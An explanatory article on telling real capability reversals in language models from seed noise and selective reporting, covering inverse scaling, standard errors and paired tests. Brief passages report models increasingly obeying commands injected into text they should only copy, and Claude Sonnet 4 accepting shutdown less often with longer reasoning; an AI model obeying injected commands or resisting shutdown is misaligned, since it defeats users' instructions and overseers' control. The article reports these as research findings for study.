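# Telling real capability reversals from seed noise and selective reporting

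## What a capability reversal is and how chance can produce one

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Models usually do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning when they are larger, train on more text, or write out more reasoning before they answer. A capability reversal is a fall in performance on a task as one of these factors increases. An apparent reversal can be real, but it can also result from chance or from selective reporting.

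One reported reversal comes from Memo Trap, a set of 936 questions that ask a model to end a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way. For example, one question asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy", so the familiar ending, "fonder", is wrong. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) gave the task to many model series, each a set of models of different sizes from one developer. In most series, accuracy fell with every increase in size. In two, OPT and PaLM, it rose slightly at the largest sizes but still ended below the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4 also scored below 50 percent. The proposed explanation is that larger models have learned the common sayings more firmly, so the instruction in the prompt affects their answers less.

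This kind of fall, in which larger models or models trained with more computation do worse, is called inverse scaling. Researchers continue to report it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which small models averaged 66.1 percent and large ones 41.5 percent. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in models that handle both images and text. The trend reversed in 101 of them when the models reasoned step by step.

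Capabilities can also reverse during training. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested the eight models of the Pythia suite at eight points in training. Scores on Memo Trap fell as training went on, and faster in the larger models. The same happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial counting questions (an apple and an orange: how many fruits?) padded with irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. A fall along one axis does not imply a fall along another. On Memo Trap itself, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved with longer reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy when extended reasoning was turned on and then held steady.

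### Where chance enters a score

A model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. Training software feeds the model batches of text in random order and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions. A single number, the training seed, usually determines both the starting weights and the order of the text. A complete training from one seed is called a training run, and a second run from another seed produces a different model from the same recipe. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes, changing only the seed, and found only moderate agreement on individual answers between runs of the same size.

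A seed's good score may come from the combination of its starting weights and data order rather than from either alone. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment that paired the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine and trained all ninety new combinations. A seed's original score predicted neither how its starting weights would do with another data order nor how its data order would do with other starting weights. With only one run per combination, the evidence for an interaction is suggestive, but the results don't support the idea that controlling one of the two would remove most of the luck.

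During a training run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints; each Pythia run has 154. Scores move between neighbouring checkpoints even when training is nearly over. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion weights. The final checkpoint's score is one draw from that range, and a researcher who picks a checkpoint after seeing the scores can choose which draw to report.

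Many models then go through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task or style of response, which involves its own random choices. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the same copy of BERT, an early Google model, 2,100 times across four tasks, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of one small final layer. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, their best run reached 77.3 percent, while earlier publications had reported about 70 for the same model. Part of that gain comes from picking the best of 625 runs, and this kind of selection is a risk whenever a paper reports only one number. Repeating only the fine-tuning can also miss the larger effect of chance in pretraining. When the *Pretraining Representation Lottery* experiment paired seven pretraining seeds with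 fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the outcome.

Testing also introduces chance. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another. Memo Trap avoids this by comparing the probabilities of the two endings directly. Tests of long reasoning can't do that, so Gema and colleagues did three runs at each reasoning budget.

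Finally, a test contains a limited set of questions, and another equally good set would have given a somewhat different score. This is question sampling error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the noise in the answers and notes that rerunning a test on the same questions, however often, does not show how large it is. A score curve that looks smooth over training can therefore still be a poor guide to how the model would do on other questions.

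### Standard deviation, standard error and p-value

The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from their average. Suppose five training runs score 58, 58, 60, 62 and 62 percent, for an average of 60. The squared distances from the average add up to 16. Dividing by four (one fewer than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

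The standard error measures how precisely the average is known, while the standard deviation measures the spread of the data (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). Here the standard error is 2 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.9 points. Training twenty more runs would leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged and cut the standard error by more than half.

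An accuracy score is also an average, of ones for right answers and zeros for wrong ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which gives a score p on n independent questions the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

In Miller's illustrations, the standard error is about 3 points for a test of 164 questions and about 0.7 for one of 5,000. For Memo Trap's 936 questions, the formula gives 1.6 points at a score of 50 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The count has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 is almost no evidence that the second model is better.

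A null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, for instance that model size makes no difference to performance on a task. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model hold. The American Statistical Association gives essentially this definition in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). Suppose a laboratory trains five pairs of models, one small and one large in each pair, and the small one wins every time. If each were equally likely to win, the probability of this result would be (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, so the p-value is about 0.03. This is how likely the result would be if size made no difference, not the probability that size makes no difference. Many fields conventionally call a p-value below 0.05 "significant".

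### One task in twenty-four

If four models of increasing size are each trained once and tested on a task where size has no effect, their scores will still differ a little through some mixture of the noise sources above. The scores can fall into 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, all equally likely, and only one is a perfect decline from the smallest model to the largest. The probability of a perfect decline is therefore 1/24, or about 0.042, which is already below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

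Across 200 such tasks, the expected number of perfect declines is 200/24, or about 8. Four model sizes and 200 tasks are realistic numbers. GPT-2, GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM each had four sizes in the evaluations of McKenzie and colleagues, and BIG-Bench, a collection of tests, has more than 200 tasks. Someone who searched such a collection and reported only the eight declines would have a paper in which performance fell steadily with model size on every task, even though chance had produced all eight results.

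The calculation assumes one run per model size, no tied scores, no true difference between the sizes, and noise with the same distribution at every size. It does not depend on how large the noise is, because scores that differ by a hundredth of a point are as likely to fall in order as scores that differ by ten. The average of eight holds even if the tasks are not independent, and in practice they are not, because the same four models are tested on every task. If the largest model comes from an unlucky run, it may do badly on many tasks at once, so one collection might show twenty perfect declines and another none.

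The assumption that size makes no true difference is the one most often false, so an estimate of eight chance reversals is too high for most real collections of tasks. Performance on most tasks rises with size, and when the rise is large, chance is unlikely to produce an apparent decline. If size made no difference on only 50 of the 200 tasks and clearly helped on the rest, the expected number of chance reversals would be about two.

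More sizes help a great deal.

| Sizes tested | Probability of a perfect decline | Expected among 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 33 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1/720 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1/40,320 | 0.005 |

Under a looser standard, more tasks qualify by chance. With four sizes, if a decline can have one neighbouring pair out of order, 4 of the 24 possible orders qualify and the expected number rises to 33. If the largest model only has to score below the smallest, half of all tasks are expected to qualify.

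By this arithmetic, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the declines on Memo Trap. Scores fell with every increase in model size in both Gopher, which has six sizes, and Chinchilla, which has four. These are private DeepMind series that McKenzie and colleagues used to check tasks from their public contest. If the noise in the two series were independent, chance alone would produce both declines with a probability of 1 in 17,280. Even across the contest's 99 entries, it would produce far fewer than one such case on average.

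### A claim about two models and a claim about a way of training

"The larger model is worse" can mean that a particular larger model does worse than a particular smaller one, or that training at the larger size usually produces a worse model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make this distinction between a model as an artifact and the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT 25 times from different seeds so that researchers could make claims about the procedure.

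A claim about two particular models needs different evidence from a claim about two model sizes. If one small model scores 60 percent on 10,000 questions and one large model scores 55 percent, each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The gap is about seven times its own standard error, so this large model is almost certainly worse than this small one on questions of this kind. But if the seed variance, the spread among runs that differ only in their training seed, is a standard deviation of 4 points at both sizes, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. With bell-shaped noise, a gap of at least 5 points in either direction would then occur in over a third of such comparisons even if the two sizes were equally good on average. Comparing the sizes reliably would take more training runs, because testing the same two models on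 even a million questions would not reduce the seed variance.

The same holds for the eight accidental declines. A long enough test could show that all eight are real differences among these four models, but it would still be wrong to attribute them to size. Michaelov and Bergen note that some of their models may have idiosyncratic features that other models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, would not share.

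Someone choosing between two finished products only needs to know which model performs better, whether or not the seed caused the difference. But the seed matters to someone deciding how large a model to train next, or arguing that scale itself causes a failure, because they need to know whether the difference comes from scale.

A false alarm can send researchers looking for the mechanism behind a chance result, or lead a company to use a smaller model that is actually worse. A missed reversal can do more harm, because scores on the benchmarks people watch may keep rising while it happens. On TruthfulQA, the larger of the early models were less likely to give true answers, and Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

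A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real reversals. With four sizes and one run each, the lowest p-value that the order of the scores can give for a decline is 1/24, so a threshold of 0.01 applied to the order alone would miss even real reversals every time.

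## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim "larger models are worse at logic" can hold for one combination of models and prompt but not for another. To make it testable, a researcher has to specify the axis (model size, for example), the range, the models, the metric, the prompt and the questions. In published cases, changing just one of these has flattened a decline or reversed it. The researcher also has to say how large a decline would matter and what result would count against the claim.

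### How the Inverse Scaling Prize chose its tasks

Memo Trap came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest with a $250,000 prize pool that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with answers, a metric, a reason to expect a decline, and a plot of results on the four sizes of GPT-3. They could test drafts on GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT while writing their questions, and might have kept the ones that happened to produce a decline, so a decline on those models was weak evidence.

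The organisers therefore also tested tasks on five model series that entrants could not query: DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and three from Anthropic, two of which were fine-tuned. To win, a task had to show a roughly steady decline on public models and inverse scaling on at least some private ones. Reviewers also considered whether the decline would reappear if someone rebuilt the task from its description. Paid workers answered a sample of the questions and agreed with the official answers at least 98 percent of the time on every winning task. This check matters because anyone can produce inverse scaling by swapping the labels on a set of true-or-false questions.

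The safeguard was weaker for entries revised for the second round, because the organisers had already sent entrants their first-round results on the private models. Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes. None won a higher prize, largely because the organisers saw no compelling demonstration of real-world harm.

### The range of sizes

The largest model in the contest's original evaluations used about 560 zettaFLOPs of training compute, where a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the winning tasks on Google's PaLM series, whose largest model has 540 billion weights and used nearly five times as much compute. Scores still fell as models grew on four tasks and rose throughout on one. On the other six, scores fell and then recovered at larger sizes, a pattern called U-shaped scaling.

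| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause of the decline | Trend on PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Learned text outweighs the prompt | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | End a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way | Learned text outweighs the prompt | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Learned text outweighs the prompt | Falls |
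| Prompt Injection | Copy a text without obeying a command inside it | Learned text outweighs the prompt | Falls |
| Modus Tollens | Judge the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Imitation of human errors | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Confusion with an easier task | Falls |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains an added "not" | Confusion with an easier task | U-shaped |
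| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Confusion with an easier task | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information | Confusion with an easier task | Falls |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples in the prompt | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Misleading examples in the prompt | Rises |

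The count of six depends on a generous definition. Wei and colleagues call a curve U-shaped if it falls and then rises up to the largest model, however small the rise. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens. A definition that required the largest model to beat the smallest would exclude those four.

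With only four sizes, a task can also easily meet the generous definition by chance. Six of the 24 possible orders of four scores fall and then rise, so if size made no difference, a task would look U-shaped a quarter of the time and show a perfect decline one time in 24. A stricter claim would specify the size at which the curve should turn and how far it should recover.

Models can also improve with scale and then get worse, as they did on Prompt Injection, where performance peaked at about one zettaFLOP. The smallest models could not do the copying task, while larger ones could but increasingly followed the inserted command. The reported trend would therefore have been an improvement if only small models had been tested and a decline if only large ones had.

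Later models do very well on some of these tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra. In 2025, Gema and colleagues gave nine of the eleven tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three stayed above 98 percent on Modus Tollens, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were close to perfect. But the experiment varied the length of reasoning, not the size of the model, so it doesn't show whether larger models within a series still do worse. A claim about "larger models" should therefore name the models and their dates.

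### The prompt and the metric

The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper used modified prompts. Later versions use the contest's exact wording, so their results can be compared with the contest's. When the team added one worked example to the prompt, all four remaining declines became U-shaped or flat. But McKenzie and colleagues found that adding examples made every model they tried worse on Sig Figs.

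A slope can improve partly because smaller models get worse. On Redefine, an example that spelled out its reasoning made scores rise with model size. But the largest model scored only about 6 points higher than it did with the plain example, and much of the new slope came from smaller models scoring lower. Anyone who reports that a prompt "fixes" a reversal should give the scores at each size as well as the trend.

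The choice of metric, which is also central to the debate over whether abilities emerge suddenly, can create or hide a fall. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, give an example from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. One question asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, and the right answer is "none of these". Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion weights gave that answer probabilities of 0.11, 0.02 and 0.18. All three preferred a wrong answer, so accuracy on this question was zero throughout. Wu and Lo score each question by

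−(1 − p)²,

where p is the probability of the right answer among the available options. On this metric the three models get −0.79, −0.96 and −0.67, which is a fall followed by a recovery. Neither metric is wrong, but "the model gives the right answer less often" and "the model gives the right answer less probability" are different claims.

The Prize organisers also warned about a metric that they had offered to entrants but that no winning task used. It compares a model's performance on two prompts. If performance improves with model size on both prompts but faster on one, the gap widens and can look like inverse scaling, even though performance has not fallen on either prompt.

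### The questions and the default answer

Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) that GPT-4 had got worse at recognising prime numbers between its March 2023 version and a later one. For example, they asked the model whether 19997 is prime and told it to think step by step before answering yes or no. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the original test contained only primes, so it had measured a change in the model's default answer.

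A right answer on a prime is weak evidence of ability, as one of the March version's responses shows. It lists divisions of 19997 by primes from 3 to 41 and concludes that no odd number up to the square root, about 141, divides it. That conclusion is correct, but the listed steps don't establish it because they stop at 41.

Some algebra shows how much the mix of questions matters. Let *a* be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and *b* the share of composite numbers that it calls not prime. If a fraction *q* of the test consists of primes, then

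accuracy = qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose one version of a model answers "prime" 95 percent of the time whatever the number, and the next version does so 5 percent of the time. On a test made only of primes, accuracy falls from 95 to 5 percent. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, it is 50 percent both times. If a is accuracy on primes and b is accuracy on composites, a + b − 1 is a useful measure because it equals zero for any model whose answer does not depend on the number, and one for a perfect model.

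Modus Tollens has the same weakness, because the right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". In most series, the smaller models scored near 100 percent and the larger ones near zero. McKenzie and colleagues think the one-sided answer key probably explains these extremes, and they saw accuracy flip several times during the training of Anthropic's models. The shift from "Yes" to "No" appeared in so many series that chance is unlikely to explain it. But without invalid arguments in the test, nobody can tell whether the larger models reasoned worse or just leaned towards "No". For the same reason, the scores above 98 percent in 2025 don't prove that the newer models can tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

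### What an average can hide

A flat average can hide a reversal. If accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent on 500 easy questions and falls from 40 to 30 percent on 500 hard ones, the overall score stays at 50 percent.

Wu and Lo found a pattern like this when they tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Among the smaller models, scores on hard questions first fell with training compute and then rose, while scores on easy questions did the opposite. The two trends roughly cancelled, so the average barely moved. Beyond a certain amount of compute, both groups improved and the average rose sharply. They saw similar patterns, to varying degrees, on five other tasks.

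This evidence is weaker because the questions were sorted by difficulty using the scores of the smaller models, and the scores of those same models were then plotted. Suppose no model can answer any of the questions, but the smallest assign equal probability to every option while the slightly larger ones put most of the probability on one option at random. Questions where that option happened to be correct would end up in the "easy" group and the others in the "hard" group. Scores would then rise with size in the easy group and fall in the hard group, although ability never changed. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the trend with another would remove this problem.

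Sorting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same procedure produced no such pattern on ARC, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) or a story comprehension test. The choice of metric also matters. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, performance on the easy questions still rose and then fell, but performance on the hard ones fell and then mostly stayed near zero instead of recovering. Anyone making a claim about hard questions therefore has to state who decided which questions were hard, and how.

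### Which models to compare

Models of different sizes often differ in other ways. The smallest PaLM model that Wei and colleagues tested had trained on 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The three larger models had each trained on nearly 780 billion, estimated from the formula that training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The left end of every PaLM curve therefore combines the effect of size with the effect of almost twenty times more text. Pythia is better for isolating the effect of size because all its models trained on the same text in the same order.

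Comparisons across model families are harder still. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At equal compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning every model on the same practice material shrank both gaps to about half a point. That material included about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

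Newer models probably led because they had already seen more material resembling the tests, though not necessarily the test questions themselves. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. This produced gaps of 9 and 22 points, similar to the original ones, which closed when both groups were fine-tuned further. The question format also mattered. On ARC Challenge, newer models led by 12 points when the prompt listed the options and asked for a choice, but had no advantage when the software compared the probabilities of the possible answers directly.

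Mixing model families can also produce false inverse scaling. If a small recent model was trained on exam questions and a large older one was not, the large one may score lower for reasons unrelated to its size. Fine-tuning every model on the same data helps, but the claim is then about fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning adds random variation of its own.

The claim also needs to specify how scale is measured, because the choice can change the conclusion. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and used a similar amount of training compute. A plot of performance against the number of weights would suggest that a model almost nine times larger is no better. If the horizontal axis is compute instead, the two models sit at nearly the same point, so comparing them can't show how performance changes with scale.

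### Setting the length of reasoning

Reasoning length is harder to control than model size because it depends on when the model stops writing. In their controlled setup, Gema and colleagues gave Claude and the open-weight models a token budget in the prompt, with an instruction in capitals to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They ran each condition three times and plotted accuracy against the average length the models actually produced, which rose only modestly with the requested budget.

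In the natural setup, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget. The researchers collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Because every question contributes one answer to each rank, differences in question difficulty cannot explain a decline in accuracy. But a model may write more because it has already made a mistake, and the longest answers did often contain repeated attempts to resolve contradictions.

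The two setups gave different results on Zebra Puzzles, a set of 200 logic puzzles. In the natural setup, all nine models did worse in their longer answers. In the controlled setup, four improved with longer reasoning and the other five showed no clear trend. These results fit the claim that longer answers are more often wrong, but not the claim that making a model reason for longer makes it worse at logic puzzles.

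The evidence is stronger for Claude Opus 4 on the counting questions padded with irrelevant mathematics. Its accuracy fell in both setups, and in a third where the model was told it need not use its whole budget. But accuracy dropped by at most 2 points when the same kind of question was padded with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment instead.

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 tests of safety-relevant behaviour on the nine models. On one, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent as its reasoning grew longer. They focused on this test because its trends were clear, while trends on most of the others were flat or noisy. The fall may well be real, but a fair statement of the claim would mention that it came from 135 combinations of test and model.

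### The smallest fall that matters

On their main tasks, Gema and colleagues counted a change in accuracy as a decline only if it exceeded 2 percentage points and the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. The second condition can be much stricter than the first. Using the earlier formula for question sampling error, two intervals around a score p on n questions separate only when the fall exceeds about

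2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

By this rule, the smallest detectable fall is 2.4 points for the 2,500 counting questions at a score near 90 percent. For the 200 Zebra Puzzles at a score near 50 percent, it is about 14 points, so a "noisy" result there is compatible with a substantial fall. Detecting a 2-point fall at that score would take about 9,600 questions. Methods that compare answers question by question usually need fewer, but the smallest fall worth detecting should still determine the size of the test.

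A claim also needs a result that would refute it, chosen before the results are known and ideally published in advance. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, for example, a task could not win if it showed no inverse scaling on the private models. Without such a rule, a defender of the claim can call an upturn a U-shape, or respond to a flat average by splitting the questions into groups until one group shows a decline.

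Here is a claim that is too vague to test:

> Larger language models are worse at following instructions.

A testable version, with illustrative numbers, could read:

> We will train models of five sizes, from 100 million to 3 billion weights, on the same text, with five training runs at each size and no fine-tuning. We will use one fixed prompt, without worked examples, to ask each model to end 2,000 familiar phrases in an unfamiliar way. An answer is correct if the model gives the requested ending a higher probability than the familiar one. We predict that average accuracy will be at least 5 percentage points lower at the largest size than at the smallest, and that the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall will exclude zero. A fall of less than 5 points would count against the claim. An equal fall when the prompt asks for the familiar ending would also count against it, because the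 larger models would then be worse at the format in general.

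## Testing whether one model is worse than another on the same questions

The cheapest test for a capability reversal requires no training, only two existing models and a set of questions that both have answered.

Suppose a small model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and a large one gets 570. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

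SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²),

or about 2.2 points. The gap of 3 points is only 1.4 times as large, which is weak evidence.

The errors are not independent, however, because both models answered the same questions. If the set happens to be easy, both scores rise, and much of that luck cancels out of the gap. How much cancels depends on how often the models agree, which the two scores alone don't reveal. The full results might look like this:

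| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 520 | 80 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 350 |

The 870 questions on which the models agree contribute nothing to the gap. All of it comes from the 130 discordant questions, which one model got right and the other got wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the small model got right (80) and *c* the number that only the large model got right (50). The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

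SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The standard error here is 1.1 points, so the gap is 2.6 standard errors. If the discordant counts had been 230 and 200, each model's score would have been unchanged, but the standard error would have been 2.1 points and the evidence weak again.

### McNemar's test as coin tossing

If the two models are equally accurate on questions of this kind, a discordant question is as likely to favour one as the other. The discordant questions then behave like tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value is the probability of at least *b* heads in *m* = b + c tosses:

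p = [C(m, b) + C(m, b + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2^m,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *m*. This is the exact one-sided form of a test that McNemar published in 1947. His original version uses (b − c)²/(b + c), which approximates the same calculation when the counts are large.

*On the Limits of Scale* tested the InternVL3.5 models on MMMU, a university-level exam with images. On five of the 39 questions about analog electronics, the model with 1 billion weights was right and the one with 2 billion was wrong, and the opposite never happened. As in the earlier example of five wins out of five, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. The 322 questions about organic chemistry included 76 discordant ones, of which the 8-billion model got 41 right and the 30-billion model got 35. The p-value is about 0.28, the probability of at least 41 heads in 76 tosses of a fair coin.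 The smaller model's net advantage is larger in chemistry (six questions against five), but a fair coin often gives a split like 41 to 35.

The minimum lead for significance grows with the number of discordant questions, though more slowly than that number:

| Discordant questions | Narrowest split with one-sided p below 0.05 | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 |
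| 76 | 46 to 30 | 16 |
| 100 | 59 to 41 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 527 to 473 | 54 |

With four or fewer discordant questions, no result can reach 0.05. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the data. Someone who would have reported a difference either way should double the p-value, which turns the 5-to-0 result into 0.06. Even 0.06 is too low here, because the case was found by searching more than 10,000 comparisons.

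### How small a fall the test can find

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this test to check whether models lose accuracy when companies make them cheaper to run. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that did part of its computation with less precise numbers scored 0.79 points lower than the original on 25,282 questions. If the two scores had been independent, the standard error of the gap would have been about 0.44 points and the result inconclusive, but the paired standard error was 0.19 points. The original alone was correct on about 1,240 questions and the lower-precision version alone on about 1,040, which gives a p-value of about 0.00002.

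The team also reports detecting a 0.3-point drop in a larger model, but the evidence for it is much weaker because the p-value was 0.025 and the test was one of 17 comparisons.

Discordant questions alone do not show that a model has become worse. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model again, 1.3 percent of its answers changed between right and wrong. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8 percent. The model was supposed to always pick the most probable next piece of text, but tiny rounding differences can change which piece that is. Another low-precision version had changed answers on 8.7 percent of questions but lost no accuracy, because the changes went equally in both directions.

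The share of discordant questions, *d*, also determines how many questions a study needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall of size δ with a two-sided threshold of 0.05, the number is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / δ².

Detecting a 2-point fall takes about 2,000 questions if the models disagree on 10 percent of them, and about 5,900 if they disagree on 30 percent. Requiring that the two confidence intervals not overlap is a stricter test. At a score near 50 percent, it needs about 9,600 questions, as calculated earlier, and would still miss the fall half the time.

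Since agreement adds nothing to the test, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose outcome rarely changes. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers. The outcome was the same every time on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Leaving those out kept 86 to 89 percent of the discordant questions in two later comparisons. This works for near-copies of one model, but it would be risky for comparing model sizes, because a larger model could do worse on questions that the small model always gets right.

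### Noise in the answers and noise in the questions

A model's verdicts on the same questions can differ between two runs almost as much as they differ from another model's. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. Only 11 of its 18 verdicts were the same both times, although the number of rejections barely changed, from nine to eight.

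Wang measures this noise and question sampling error separately with the law of total variance. Let p_i be the probability that a model answers question *i* correctly, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (p_i − p̄)² + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

The left side is the total variance of a single answer's score. The first term on the right comes from differences between questions, and the second from randomness in the answers. For example, two models might both average 60 percent. One always gets the same 60 percent of questions right, so all its variance comes from the questions. The other has a 60 percent chance of getting each question right, so all its variance comes from the answers. After one run each, their scores are equally uncertain, but repeated runs reduce the uncertainty only for the second model.

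If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the standard error of its average score is

SE = √((question variance + answer variance / K) / n).

The same formula applies to the gap between two models if both variances are for the difference in their scores. The researcher averages each model's *K* answers to each question and then compares the averages question by question. Counting all the answers as separate questions would make the result look far more certain than it is.

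For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these typical figures at about 50 percent accuracy:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

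Pairing and averaging work well together because they remove different kinds of noise. In most of Wang's comparisons, most of the noise left after pairing came from the answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from the answers for two models trained from the same checkpoint. By averaging 36 answers per question there, researchers could detect effects about a quarter as large.

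Wang also found a rule of thumb for scores published without question-level results. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually close to the standard error of either score alone. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance, because the noise is then closer to that of two independent scores. Many reported reversals involve models near chance, so their error bars should be wider than the rule suggests.

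Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to remove answer noise with less computation. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. This removes the answer noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the questions can't reduce that variance.

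Average accuracy is not always the measure that matters. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60 percent chance of getting each question right and another has a 90 percent chance. If each model answered every question many times and gave its most common answer, both would score 100 percent. A drop in average accuracy can therefore disappear under majority voting.

### Small mathematics tests

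Relying on one run is riskiest when a test has few questions and each requires long reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each. Changing the evaluation seed changes the random choices a model makes while answering, but not the model itself. The tests included AIME'24 and AMC'23, which are sets of 30 and 40 competition problems. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds.

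The upper figure is probably a range between runs, not a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or about 9.1 points. In the paper's results over ten seeds, the standard deviations on these tests are mostly between 3 and 6 points and reach about 9. That is still a lot of variation, since one question on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 points.

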